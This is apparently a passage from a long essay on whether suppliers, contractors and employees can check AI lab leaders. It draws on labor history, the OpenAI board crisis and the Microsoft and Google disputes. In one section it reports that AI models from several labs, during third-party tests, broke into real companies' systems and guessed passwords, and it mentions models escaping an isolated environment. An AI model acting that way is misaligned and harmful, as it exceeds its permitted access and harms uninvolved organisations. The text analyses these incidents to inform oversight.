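A well-documented case of a supplier refusing service involves an army rather than an AI lab. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm. On September 25, the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

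Nobody in the Israeli chain of command could overrule that decision. But Microsoft took 50 days from the first article to make it, and might not have done so without outside help. Because the company had promised not to read its customers' data, the reviewers worked from its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which contained evidence that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get. After an earlier review, Microsoft had said in May that it believed it had kept its human rights commitments.

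Unit 8200 had moved its data out of the Netherlands by the time Microsoft acted. It did so within days of the first article and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's follow-up, carried in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local news outlets they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the early move makes the claim believable.

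Microsoft was also under pressure from its investors and employees, some of whom had protested at its headquarters. A lab leader who rents Microsoft's computers therefore has to consider how Microsoft's employees might react as well as his own, and he can't fire Microsoft's. But Microsoft's employees can only react to what they know, and the protesters knew about the surveillance largely because journalists had exposed it.

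### What a cloud company could do to a lab

A lab that only needed to keep using a finished model could escape a cutoff even more easily than the Israeli unit did. The unit's archive of calls reportedly held as much as 8,000 terabytes. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about four terabytes. Copying it to another supplier over a ten-gigabit connection would take about an hour.

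Moving a large training run is much harder, because few suppliers have 100,000 spare GPUs. A cloud company could therefore seriously delay a leader who still had to train the model he wanted. Having several suppliers reduces the damage. Anthropic has reportedly promised $252 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, with 44% of it going to Google, so losing any one of the three would hurt Anthropic but not stop it.

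The supplier would also have to know that something was wrong. Cloud companies try to design their systems so that their own staff can't read what customers store or run. This protects model weights from theft by a technician, but it also prevents the supplier from distinguishing an ordinary training run from one that plants a secret loyalty. As in Microsoft's review, the supplier would mostly see how much the customer used.

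A supplier may also cut off a lab for bad reasons. Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's, so a refusal that it justified on safety grounds could help its own business. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers if cutoffs become common. Labs could likewise build more of their own data centers, which would leave fewer outsiders to restrain them.

### Google's raters

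Raters, unlike cloud technicians, can see what behavior a lab wants to reward. Ricardo Levario, one of GlobalLogic's first raters for Google, graded and rewrote answers, and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. If such instructions began to favor answers that served the chief executive's interests, a rater might well notice.

But raters are easy to remove. On January 21, 2025, Levario and other union members sent all 1,800 of their colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions through GlobalLogic's social channels. Two weeks later the company banned workers from using those channels during working hours. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. Fraizer says that GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday morning and that Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m.

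The Alphabet Workers Union then filed a case with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles such disputes. According to Fortune (2025), the union alleged that GlobalLogic had illegally restricted raters from discussing their pay and fired one for starting conversations about it. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) relays a WIRED report that more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products, most of them employed by GlobalLogic, lost their jobs without warning that August. Many suspected retaliation for raising concerns about pay and job security. Others feared that they had trained their own replacement, since internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was developing an AI system to do the rating. One said the company had told him only that the project was winding down.

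The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one could be. GlobalLogic had already reduced its raters from about 1,800 in January to 1,400 by May, so some of the August cuts may have been unrelated to the complaints. The workers were objecting to their own conditions rather than to an improper order from Google's leadership, but a rater who wanted to report such an order would have been in the same weak position.

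Google told WIRED that the raters were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not Google, and that those companies were responsible for their conditions. It also said it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. Fraizer points out that even if the raters won a union contract, Google could still cancel the GlobalLogic contract their work depends on.

US labor law may change this for some contractors. In April 2026, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google and Accenture Flex, a subcontractor, must bargain as joint employers with a union of writers and design analysts (Bloomberg Government, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, 2026). Google says it doesn't employ these workers and will appeal (Allen Smith, *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). Even if Google loses, bargaining over pay wouldn't by itself give them a say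 in how Google trains its models.

Contractors also have fewer chances to compare what they know. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic told its content moderators not to ask each other too many questions. If a lab divided a suspicious set of instructions among eight firms, the workers at each might see nothing odd in their share. Somebody would have to compare the instructions across firms, and a contractor who asked around could be breaking a workplace rule.

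### Four labs and one tester

Irregular's 2026 tests show how hard it can be to assign responsibility when a lab and a supplier each handle part of a job. The firm had models try to break into fictional companies. The test machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't, and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI entered real companies' systems.

In one of Google's three cases, a fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the Gemini model guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two it found login details in public repositories. Google says the model stopped each time, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that it did so once it realized the companies were real. (The newspaper counts the July attack on Hugging Face among the Irregular incidents, but Anthropic describes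 that attack differently, as models breaking out of an isolated environment through an unknown vulnerability.)

The companies gave different accounts of who was at fault. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Anthropic at first blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still mentioned the misconfiguration in the outside firm's environment, but also admitted a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Irregular said the incident was neither an escape from a test environment nor a sophisticated attack, according to Semafor's *Hacks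 put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

| Company | Its part in the tests | Its public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Ran the test environment | It had fixed all known issues on its side |
| Anthropic | Set the targets for its models | Misconfiguration, its own security failure and its models' behavior |
| Meta | Supplied a model | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Supplied a model | The model stopped and did no damage |

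Each explanation could be true, because several people could have prevented the break-ins. BTW Media reports that Anthropic set the targets while Irregular operated the environment. An employee at either company could have checked whether the machines could reach the internet, and each may have assumed that someone at the other company had. The victims weren't a dependable safeguard either, since two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

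The public learned about the incidents in stages. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found its first three incidents, and published them on July 30. Meta's case became public in early August. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a much larger search had brought Anthropic's total to four, all in tests built by the same partner. Google confirmed its cases only in mid-September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had told the three affected companies but didn't think it needed to tell the public, because the model had caused no damage.

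Irregular knew more than any of its customers. Before Google's cases became public, a spokesperson for the firm refused to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said that all the breaches came from the same issue and that it had informed the labs in late July, according to *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Business Times. By that account, Google already knew when the spokesperson refused to answer.

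An outside tester that serves several labs can notice a pattern that no single lab's employees could see, such as several labs' leaders asking for models with the same safeguard removed. But a tester that shares such information freely will lose clients, and Irregular's silence about Google suggests that the public can't count on being told.

A leader could also divide responsibility deliberately, for example by buying training examples from one firm, having a second rate the results and renting computers from a third. Each firm would see an ordinary order from a large customer, and only someone at the lab who handled all three contracts could see the whole project.

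### An outsider gets into Mythos

Contractors can also weaken a lab's security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the day Anthropic announced the program. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

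The group still had to find the model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group guessed its location from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices. That knowledge came from an earlier theft of data from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to give feedback on AI models. The thieves had exploited a compromised open-source tool that Mercor used, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A weakness in a supplier's software may therefore have helped the group reach Anthropic's model, even though Anthropic didn't run that software.

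Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no sign that its own systems were affected. Bloomberg's source gave a more detailed account and supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had reportedly avoided using the model for hacking and still had access when the story appeared.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the companies in the program probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen." He advised limiting access to the most vital systems. But removing outside testers would also remove potential witnesses, as cutting the number of insiders does.

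The lab could instead give testers narrower access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a Google-funded paper based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation, including stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. The paper recommends giving evaluators only the access a test needs, for a limited time. But it also finds that no widely accepted framework specifies how much access each kind of test requires, and that too little access can make a test misleading.

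### Contract terms that would make a supplier a check

Most security terms protect the lab from the supplier. A supplier needs different terms if it is to restrain the lab's leaders.

The contract should say which acts allow the supplier to suspend service, and let the supplier decide whether one has occurred. Microsoft could point to a ban on mass surveillance in its standard terms. A cloud company's contract with a lab could forbid training a model to serve one person in secret, or running large jobs that the lab has hidden from its board. A vague ban on "misuse" would give the supplier more freedom, but would also make it easier for the lab to sue and for a rival to abuse the clause.

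The supplier also needs information. A lab could give its cloud company a monthly list of large training runs, certified by someone other than the chief executive. The supplier could then compare the total with its own usage records without reading any customer data. The European Union's code of practice for AI models already commits the companies that sign it to provide testers with "sufficient access, information, time and resources," though Hurel and colleagues note that it doesn't define how much access is appropriate.

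Confidentiality clauses should let the supplier warn the lab's board and a regulator. Otherwise the supplier will probably raise concerns with the manager who runs the contract, and that manager may report to the person the concerns are about. Every subcontractor should have the same exception, because a staffing agency's raters may know something that nobody at a supplier such as GlobalLogic does. Workers who use the exception would still need legal protection from retaliation, which contractors often lack.

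The contract also has to specify who has authority to act for the lab. Guards and data-center operators usually take instructions from a named representative of the customer. If the chief executive chose that person and the board then dismisses the chief executive, the contractor may keep obeying the representative instead of the board. A clause letting the board replace the representative by written notice would cost nothing and might prevent this.

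Leadership shouldn't be able to end the contract quietly. A US-listed company that changes its financial auditor has to announce the change and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. A lab could promise the same for its testers and require its independent directors to approve any dismissal. The contract should also name one person responsible for each routine safety measure. Hurel and colleagues assign some controls to the lab, some to the evaluator and some to both. Checking the internet connection was probably a shared task of this kind that nobody did properly in Irregular's tests.

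### Would a dependent supplier use them?

A supplier that gets most of its income from one lab may never use its contractual rights against that lab. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing firm expects $24 million in profit over the three years left on its contract with a lab, and finds evidence of a serious abuse. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being publicly exposed and losing $100 million in lawsuits. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $10 million, while suspending service costs $24 million in lost profit, so a firm that cares only about money stays silent.

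Either of two changes would reverse the result. If the contract required the lab to pay the firm two years' profit after a justified suspension, suspending would cost the firm only $8 million. If the firm had other customers worth $200 million who would leave after a scandal, the expected cost of silence would rise to $30 million. A tester with many customers therefore has more reason to refuse an improper job, and is also better able to survive refusing. Some people at the firm would also refuse out of conscience, and an employer that can afford to lose the contract is more likely to support them.

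Irregular has at least four large customers, which should make it less dependent on any one of them. But all four are AI labs, and they might all avoid a tester known for exposing its clients. Work for governments, insurers or banks would make such a firm more independent.

A large company isn't necessarily independent of its customers. Microsoft could easily afford to lose the Israeli unit's business, but after press reports and protests it disabled only some services, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Google would lose far more by cutting off Anthropic, given the size of their contract.

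## What happens when workers who are hard to replace refuse

Air traffic controllers take years to train, and airliners can't safely use busy airports without them. In August 1981 most of the controllers in the United States went on strike, and the government dismissed them and kept most flights going. Controllers had done much better with a smaller stoppage in 1970. Staff at AI companies have also had mixed results, and their clearest success was getting a chief executive reinstated.

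### The 1981 controllers' strike

The controllers worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and most belonged to the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO). *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, puts the cost of the union's 1981 demands at $770 million. The demands included a $10,000 raise for every controller and a 32-hour week. The FAA offered $40 million. In June the two sides reached a deal that would have raised pay by up to 11%, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*, but the union's members voted it down.

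Federal law forbids government employees to strike, but nearly 13,000 air traffic controllers walked out on August 3, 1981. Their union had supported President Reagan in the 1980 election, and many strikers expected him to give in. "I thought Reagan was bluffing," one said. Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, about 1,650 did, and he dismissed the other 11,350. The union lost its right to represent controllers and faced $34 million in fines.

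The FAA had a plan ready. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who hadn't joined the strike and 900 military controllers took over the work. (Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* counted 5,000 non-strikers.) Airlines at major airports cut their peak-hour schedules by half, which spread the traffic more evenly over the day. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated that August and September and reported in *Air Traffic Control System* that the weakened system could still handle 75% to 83% of the airlines' earlier schedules.

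The strikers complained that their replacements were working 60 hours a week. If all 5,900 did so, they worked as many hours as 8,850 people on a 40-hour week, or about half the 17,272 controllers the FAA had before the strike. Half the labor could handle about four-fifths of the flights partly because managers could choose which flights to delay. The FAA had also believed before the strike that it had more controllers than it needed.

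Replacing the strikers' experience took much longer. The FAA's training school received more than 45,000 applications within four weeks, but about half of the people it hired failed or dropped out. Before the strike, new controllers took four to five years on average to qualify fully. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, tracked the recovery in two reports, *Aviation Safety* (1986) and *Aviation Safety* (1991).

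| Date | Fully qualified controllers |
|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,200 |
| Just after the strike | 3,400 (5,000 in the 1991 report) |
| September 1985 | 9,300 |
| September 1990 | 10,800 |

By the spring of 1984 the FAA had lifted its last strike restrictions on air traffic, according to *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike* (2012). Two years later GAO wanted new restrictions because controllers were "stretched too thin," and a safety foundation it consulted judged the system less safe than before the strike. By 1990 the FAA employed as many controllers in total as before the strike, but it was still short about 2,400 fully qualified controllers, and the airlines were flying almost 30% more.

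The striking air traffic controllers were about as hard to replace as they had believed, but the government could outlast them without replacing them fully. Airlines, which didn't employ the strikers, bore much of the early cost, nearly $30 million a day according to Time. The leader of a lab could similarly respond to a walkout by cutting service to customers first and his own project last.

The government barred the strikers from returning until 1993, and the FAA had rehired only about 850 by 2006, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. When GAO surveyed the FAA's controllers, supervisors and staff in 1986, about 60% opposed rehiring any of the strikers.

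### Smaller groups that did better

Because they couldn't legally strike, more than 2,000 air traffic controllers called in sick in March 1970 and nearly halted commercial flights. Courts soon ordered them back to work. But the controllers later won better pay and retirement benefits, and by 1980 their union had the best bargaining position of any public-sector union, according to Butterworth and colleagues. It's hard to say how much the sick-out contributed, since controllers staged several more slowdowns in the 1970s and air traffic was growing.

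The two stoppages are unusually easy to compare because they involved the same profession, employer and ban on strikes. The most important difference was probably how well the FAA could replace the absent controllers. It struggled to do so in 1970, and the disruptions of that period gave it reason to write the contingency plan it used in 1981, so the union's early success helped to defeat it later. The government also had more room to compromise when controllers claimed to be ill than in 1981, when an open strike forced Reagan either to enforce the law or to concede that he wouldn't.

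In 1981 the strikers also lacked support. News coverage concentrated on the $10,000 raise they wanted, when they already earned about $20,000 to $49,000. Most airline pilots opposed the strike and helped keep the system safe by watching more closely for other aircraft. Controllers abroad boycotted some flights in sympathy, but Aviation Week (1981) reported that their governments were working to stop the boycotts.

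An even smaller group had a much faster effect in January 2019. Part of the federal government had been shut down for 35 days over President Trump's demand for border wall money, and air traffic controllers were working without pay. On January 25, ten controllers stayed home from two centers that direct East Coast traffic. The FAA briefly stopped flights into New York's LaGuardia Airport, delays spread, and that afternoon Trump agreed to reopen the government without the money. He was already under pressure from polls and from senators in his own party, so the absences may have affected when he gave in more than whether he did. The controllers' union said it hadn't organized the absences.

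Those ten absences did harm within hours, before anyone could bring in substitutes. Nobody had openly broken the law, and the public could easily sympathize with people who hadn't been paid for a month. Trump could also end the problem immediately. An approver who refuses to let anyone copy model weights could cause trouble just as quickly, but a walkout by repair technicians would be more like the 1981 strike.

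Guards who refuse an order also lose the advantage of surprise, so the chief executive will probably have a second guard company ready the next time.

### Google's staff and military contracts

Employees of AI companies have mostly protested about what their employers sell and to whom. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which ended in 2019, and pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated accepted norms.

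The staff changed Google's decision, but the Pentagon continued the work with Palantir, as Lovely recounts. The US military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, so the employees' victory there lasted less than seven years.

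A 2024 protest at Google against Project Nimbus failed. Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, shared with Amazon, to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google dismissed about 50 employees who had protested and kept the contract. (The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) gives the number as 28, which was the first round of dismissals.) Google had less reason to give in than it had over Maven, because Nimbus was worth far more and far fewer people protested.

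In 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified military work. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements that allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of their AI.

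The contracts reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." This is close to what the first letter asked for, though nobody has shown that the letter influenced the wording. But according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the companies have no right to veto what the government does with their technology. If an employee discovered a forbidden use and complained to Google, Google couldn't stop it under the contract.

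These letters put little pressure on Google because the signers kept working. Google's parent company employs about 190,000 people, so 1,000 signatures represent roughly half of one percent of its workforce. Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. Because the leaders made that choice, their refusal isn't evidence that staff can make leaders refuse.

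### The DeepMind union and its research strike

Employees at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, are trying to gain more leverage by unionizing. In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at the lab's London office voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition for their union and another, Unite. Because only existing members of the union voted, Google could truthfully say that there had been no vote to unionize, and the result doesn't show what other staff thought.

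The organizers want Google to stop letting the US and Israeli militaries use its AI, restore its 2018 pledge and create an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds. A DeepMind software developer told The National that leadership had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures.

If Google refuses, staff have considered a "research strike," in which they would avoid work likely to improve the Gemini models significantly but keep making small updates so that managers wouldn't detect the strike. This would protect them from dismissal, because research often yields nothing for weeks. For the same reason, the strike would put no pressure on Google until somebody announced it. Managers would then look for the strikers and might reassign the most important work. The harm to Gemini would also come slowly, as the harm to the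 FAA did when it lost the controllers' experience.

DeepMind declined to recognize the unions voluntarily in May, but agreed to talks through Acas, the UK's conciliation service, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian account of the Guardian's reporting. The talks left the unions unsatisfied. On November 12 they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The union's national officer for technology said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

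The ballot still hadn't taken place by December 1, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article in a pro-labor newsletter. About 1,200 employees would be covered, and the organizers hope more than half will vote.

A victory might not give the union a say over military contracts. DeepMind argues that it would have to bargain only about holiday pay and hours, and UK law normally limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays. The organizers' best chance may be the individual right to refuse, since they can present it as a question of an employee's duties. If they won it, Google could still sign any contract, but it would have to find people willing to do the work.

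A new UK law also gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Google then agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). That gives organizers access to staff but doesn't make the staff harder to replace.

Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the union, resigned over DeepMind's military contracts and published the terms of its employment agreement, which bar staff from ever criticizing the company. DeepMind is now looking to change those terms, according to Steinhorn. If it does, one person will have won a concession by publishing a document, without a work stoppage. Liguori thinks labs "cannot afford strikes," though she says a strike isn't close. The organizers want a union soon because they expect automation to give companies a reason to call researchers replaceable.

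### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. It gave almost no details. A nonprofit controlled the company, so the board didn't need the consent of investors or staff.

By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and, according to the letter, had assured the employees that there were jobs for all of them too. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

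OpenAI's employees had nearly all the advantages that the air traffic controllers lacked. More than 90% of them acted together, they could legally quit, and another employer was ready to hire them. The board had no one to replace them and could have lost most of its staff within days. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

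The employees may have been right to defeat the board. A law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. At the time, though, the employees knew Altman and couldn't assess the accusation against him, because the board had not shown them its evidence. A board that needs staff to carry out a dismissal should be ready to explain it to them the same day.

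Employees are also safer using their power for a leader than against one. The people who signed OpenAI's letter could expect a grateful chief executive if they won and a job at Microsoft if they lost. The Google employees who protested against Nimbus had nothing to gain personally, and they lost their jobs when the protest failed.

### Technicians, guards and lawyers

The air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981 shared an employer, a profession and a union, PATCO, with years of experience in organizing stoppages. According to UTA Libraries, PATCO thought the strike could work if every member took part. About 85% did, which was not enough. An automated lab's remaining staff would have much less in common. Its technicians might be employed by three cloud companies and its guards by a security firm, while its lawyers might work near the chief executive.

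Suppose a refusal would work only if the staff of all five employers joined it, and each group independently had a 70% chance of joining. All five would join about 17% of the time. The chance is better if each group knows that the others will act, but workers at different companies may have no lawful or private way to tell each other.

The FAA's experience with its technicians is discouraging too. The technicians, who maintain radar and communications equipment, took three to five years to train. When many retired in the late 1980s, the agency hired contractors, used more overtime and reduced maintenance coverage. GAO's *FAA Staffing* found that reliability and safety had not greatly deteriorated. Equipment failures caused only about 2% of aircraft delays. The technicians left gradually, which gave managers more time to adapt than a walkout would, but spare servers in a data center would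 also give a lab's managers time.

Guards can do more immediate harm by refusing to open a building, or by refusing to remove someone who has shut it down. But a new guard needs little training. When other workers strike, guards also control whether their replacements can get in, and Congress had such conflicts in mind in 1947 when it restricted which unions could represent guards. The National Labor Relations Board can't certify a union for guards that also admits other kinds of workers. An employer may voluntarily recognize a mixed union, but a lab's leader is unlikely to. So if the technicians walk out, the guards will probably belong to a different union or to none, and their job will be to let the replacements in.

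Lawyers usually refuse one at a time. Professional rules require a lawyer to withdraw if continuing would mean breaking the law, and generally allow it if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. A lawyer who leaves must avoid harming the client's interests unnecessarily, so lawyers can't easily threaten a damaging walkout as the controllers did. Their refusals matter mostly because of how others react, as in the public outcry after two Justice Department officials defied Nixon in 1973.

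Technicians and guards could get some of the same effect if a refusal by either group automatically alerted someone outside leadership. For example, they could agree in advance that no technician will connect servers missing from the company's list, and no guard will admit a crew to do it, until a named director confirms the order. Neither group would have to strike for months. The leader could still bring in another crew and another guard company, but the director would already know about the order.

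## How leadership can weaken its remaining staff as a check

An agreement among technicians and guards to take suspicious orders to a director would work only if some of them still had jobs at the lab when such an order arrived, noticed it and dared to report it. A leader can make each of these less likely years in advance, often through ordinary business practices. Labs also have good reasons for most of these practices, because they need to protect their secrets from thieves, spies and employees who leak.

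### Telling people only what they need to know

A leader can split a suspicious project among the lab's own teams, as he could among contractors, so that no employee sees all of it. This mainly makes it harder for staff to notice what the project is for, but it also makes it harder to expose, because an employee who knows only one part can't prove the purpose of the whole.

Secrecy within a project can keep ordinary workers from knowing its purpose without stopping a well-placed spy. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Most learned they had been helping to build an atomic bomb only after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers worked, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union.

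Stix and colleagues would limit access, but they also recommend that before a lab starts using a new model internally, it describe the model's abilities and safety measures in a document for government agencies and employees with clearance. If the chief executive decided who got clearance, though, the only employees reading the document might be people he trusted.

### Asking an AI agent instead of a person

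Leadership can also give a task to an AI agent instead of an engineer who might object. The engineer keeps her job but never sees the request, so she can't refuse or report it.

Suppose an improper plan needs 20 acts by different people, each with a 10% chance of objecting (an invented figure). There is a 12% chance that nobody objects. If obedient agents carry out 15 of the acts, the chance rises to 59%.

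There is no well-documented case of a leader using agents to avoid an objection, but some executives already take their ideas to an AI system before taking them to colleagues. Stix and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on his new routine: "I think with AI and work with my colleagues." The habit is harmless in itself, but colleagues may then hear about a plan only after the leader has prepared answers to their objections.

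Agents usually leave a fuller record than a conversation between two people does. If someone independent of the leader keeps that record, giving requests to agents instead of staff could make an improper order easier to prove.

### Contracts and shares

Many AI companies pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning they come to own them in stages, often over four years. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reported that some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign.

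The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, putting nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After Vox published the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the equity cancellation provision and that he hadn't known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). But Gizmodo reported that he had signed some of the documents that contained it. He may have signed them without reading them closely.

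OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from promises they had already made.

A company can keep people quiet with a threat it never carries out. Nobody can count the warnings that former employees decided not to give. Those who signed an agreement to stay quiet couldn't mention it, so outsiders couldn't tell who was bound by it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns."

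Unvested shares give a company a hold over its staff without any special clause. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns in protest after one year, she loses $3 million, and she loses the same amount if the company dismisses her for refusing an order. The shares discourage staff from refusing orders as well as from exposing what leadership does. If the company is publicly listed, she can usually sell the $1 million in shares that have vested, which gives her more freedom, but she would still lose the unvested $3 million.

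Companies use vesting to stop people from leaving as soon as they receive their shares, and they need confidentiality terms to protect trade secrets. A lifelong ban on criticism is much harder to justify, since a former employee can criticize a company without revealing any secrets.

### Watching for leaks

A company can look for a leaker by checking who opened or copied a document and whom they wrote to. AI makes it easy to do this for every employee all the time. Such monitoring mainly discourages employees from exposing wrongdoing, because someone collecting evidence for a regulator may copy the same files as someone planning to sell them to a rival.

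Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, ten of whom are leaking secrets. If its software flags 80% of the leakers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag eight leakers and about 50 innocent people. Investigators may clear all 50, but those employees will then know how closely the company watches them. A leader who decides which of the 58 cases to pursue could also investigate his critics first.

When a company dismisses someone over an alleged leak, the public usually has only two accounts, which outsiders can't fully check. In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team. She had protested how the company parted with her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had written about the environmental impact of AI. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She later said she had been terrified that she would never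 work in technology again, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending directors a memo that criticized its security, and had cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

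Both companies may have found real breaches of their rules. But an employee who thinks the company is ignoring a danger has more reason than most to copy documents or seek outside advice, so managers who enforce a strict rule against leaks will catch objectors particularly often, even if they apply it fairly.

### Dismissal, hiring and pay

When leadership dismisses an employee for objecting, it can appoint a replacement, and it warns other staff not to object. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, an allegation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will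 decide for themselves whether it was.

A leader who is willing to wait can reshape a lab's staff without dismissing anyone. If 20% of the staff leave each year and he approves every replacement, he will have chosen about half the staff after three years. He can prefer people who admire him or who depend on the company for a visa. Staff who object may also leave on their own. William Saunders, a safety researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2024 because he was worried about the company's direction. Resigning let him speak to a Senate committee that September, but it left OpenAI with one fewer internal critic.

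Pay can also make staff less willing to refuse orders. An automated lab could afford very large salaries for the few people who approve training runs or control access to the weights. There is a good reason to pay them well, because it makes them harder to bribe. But high pay is more likely to discourage refusal if a large part of it is a yearly bonus that the chief executive sets.

### Appeals to national security

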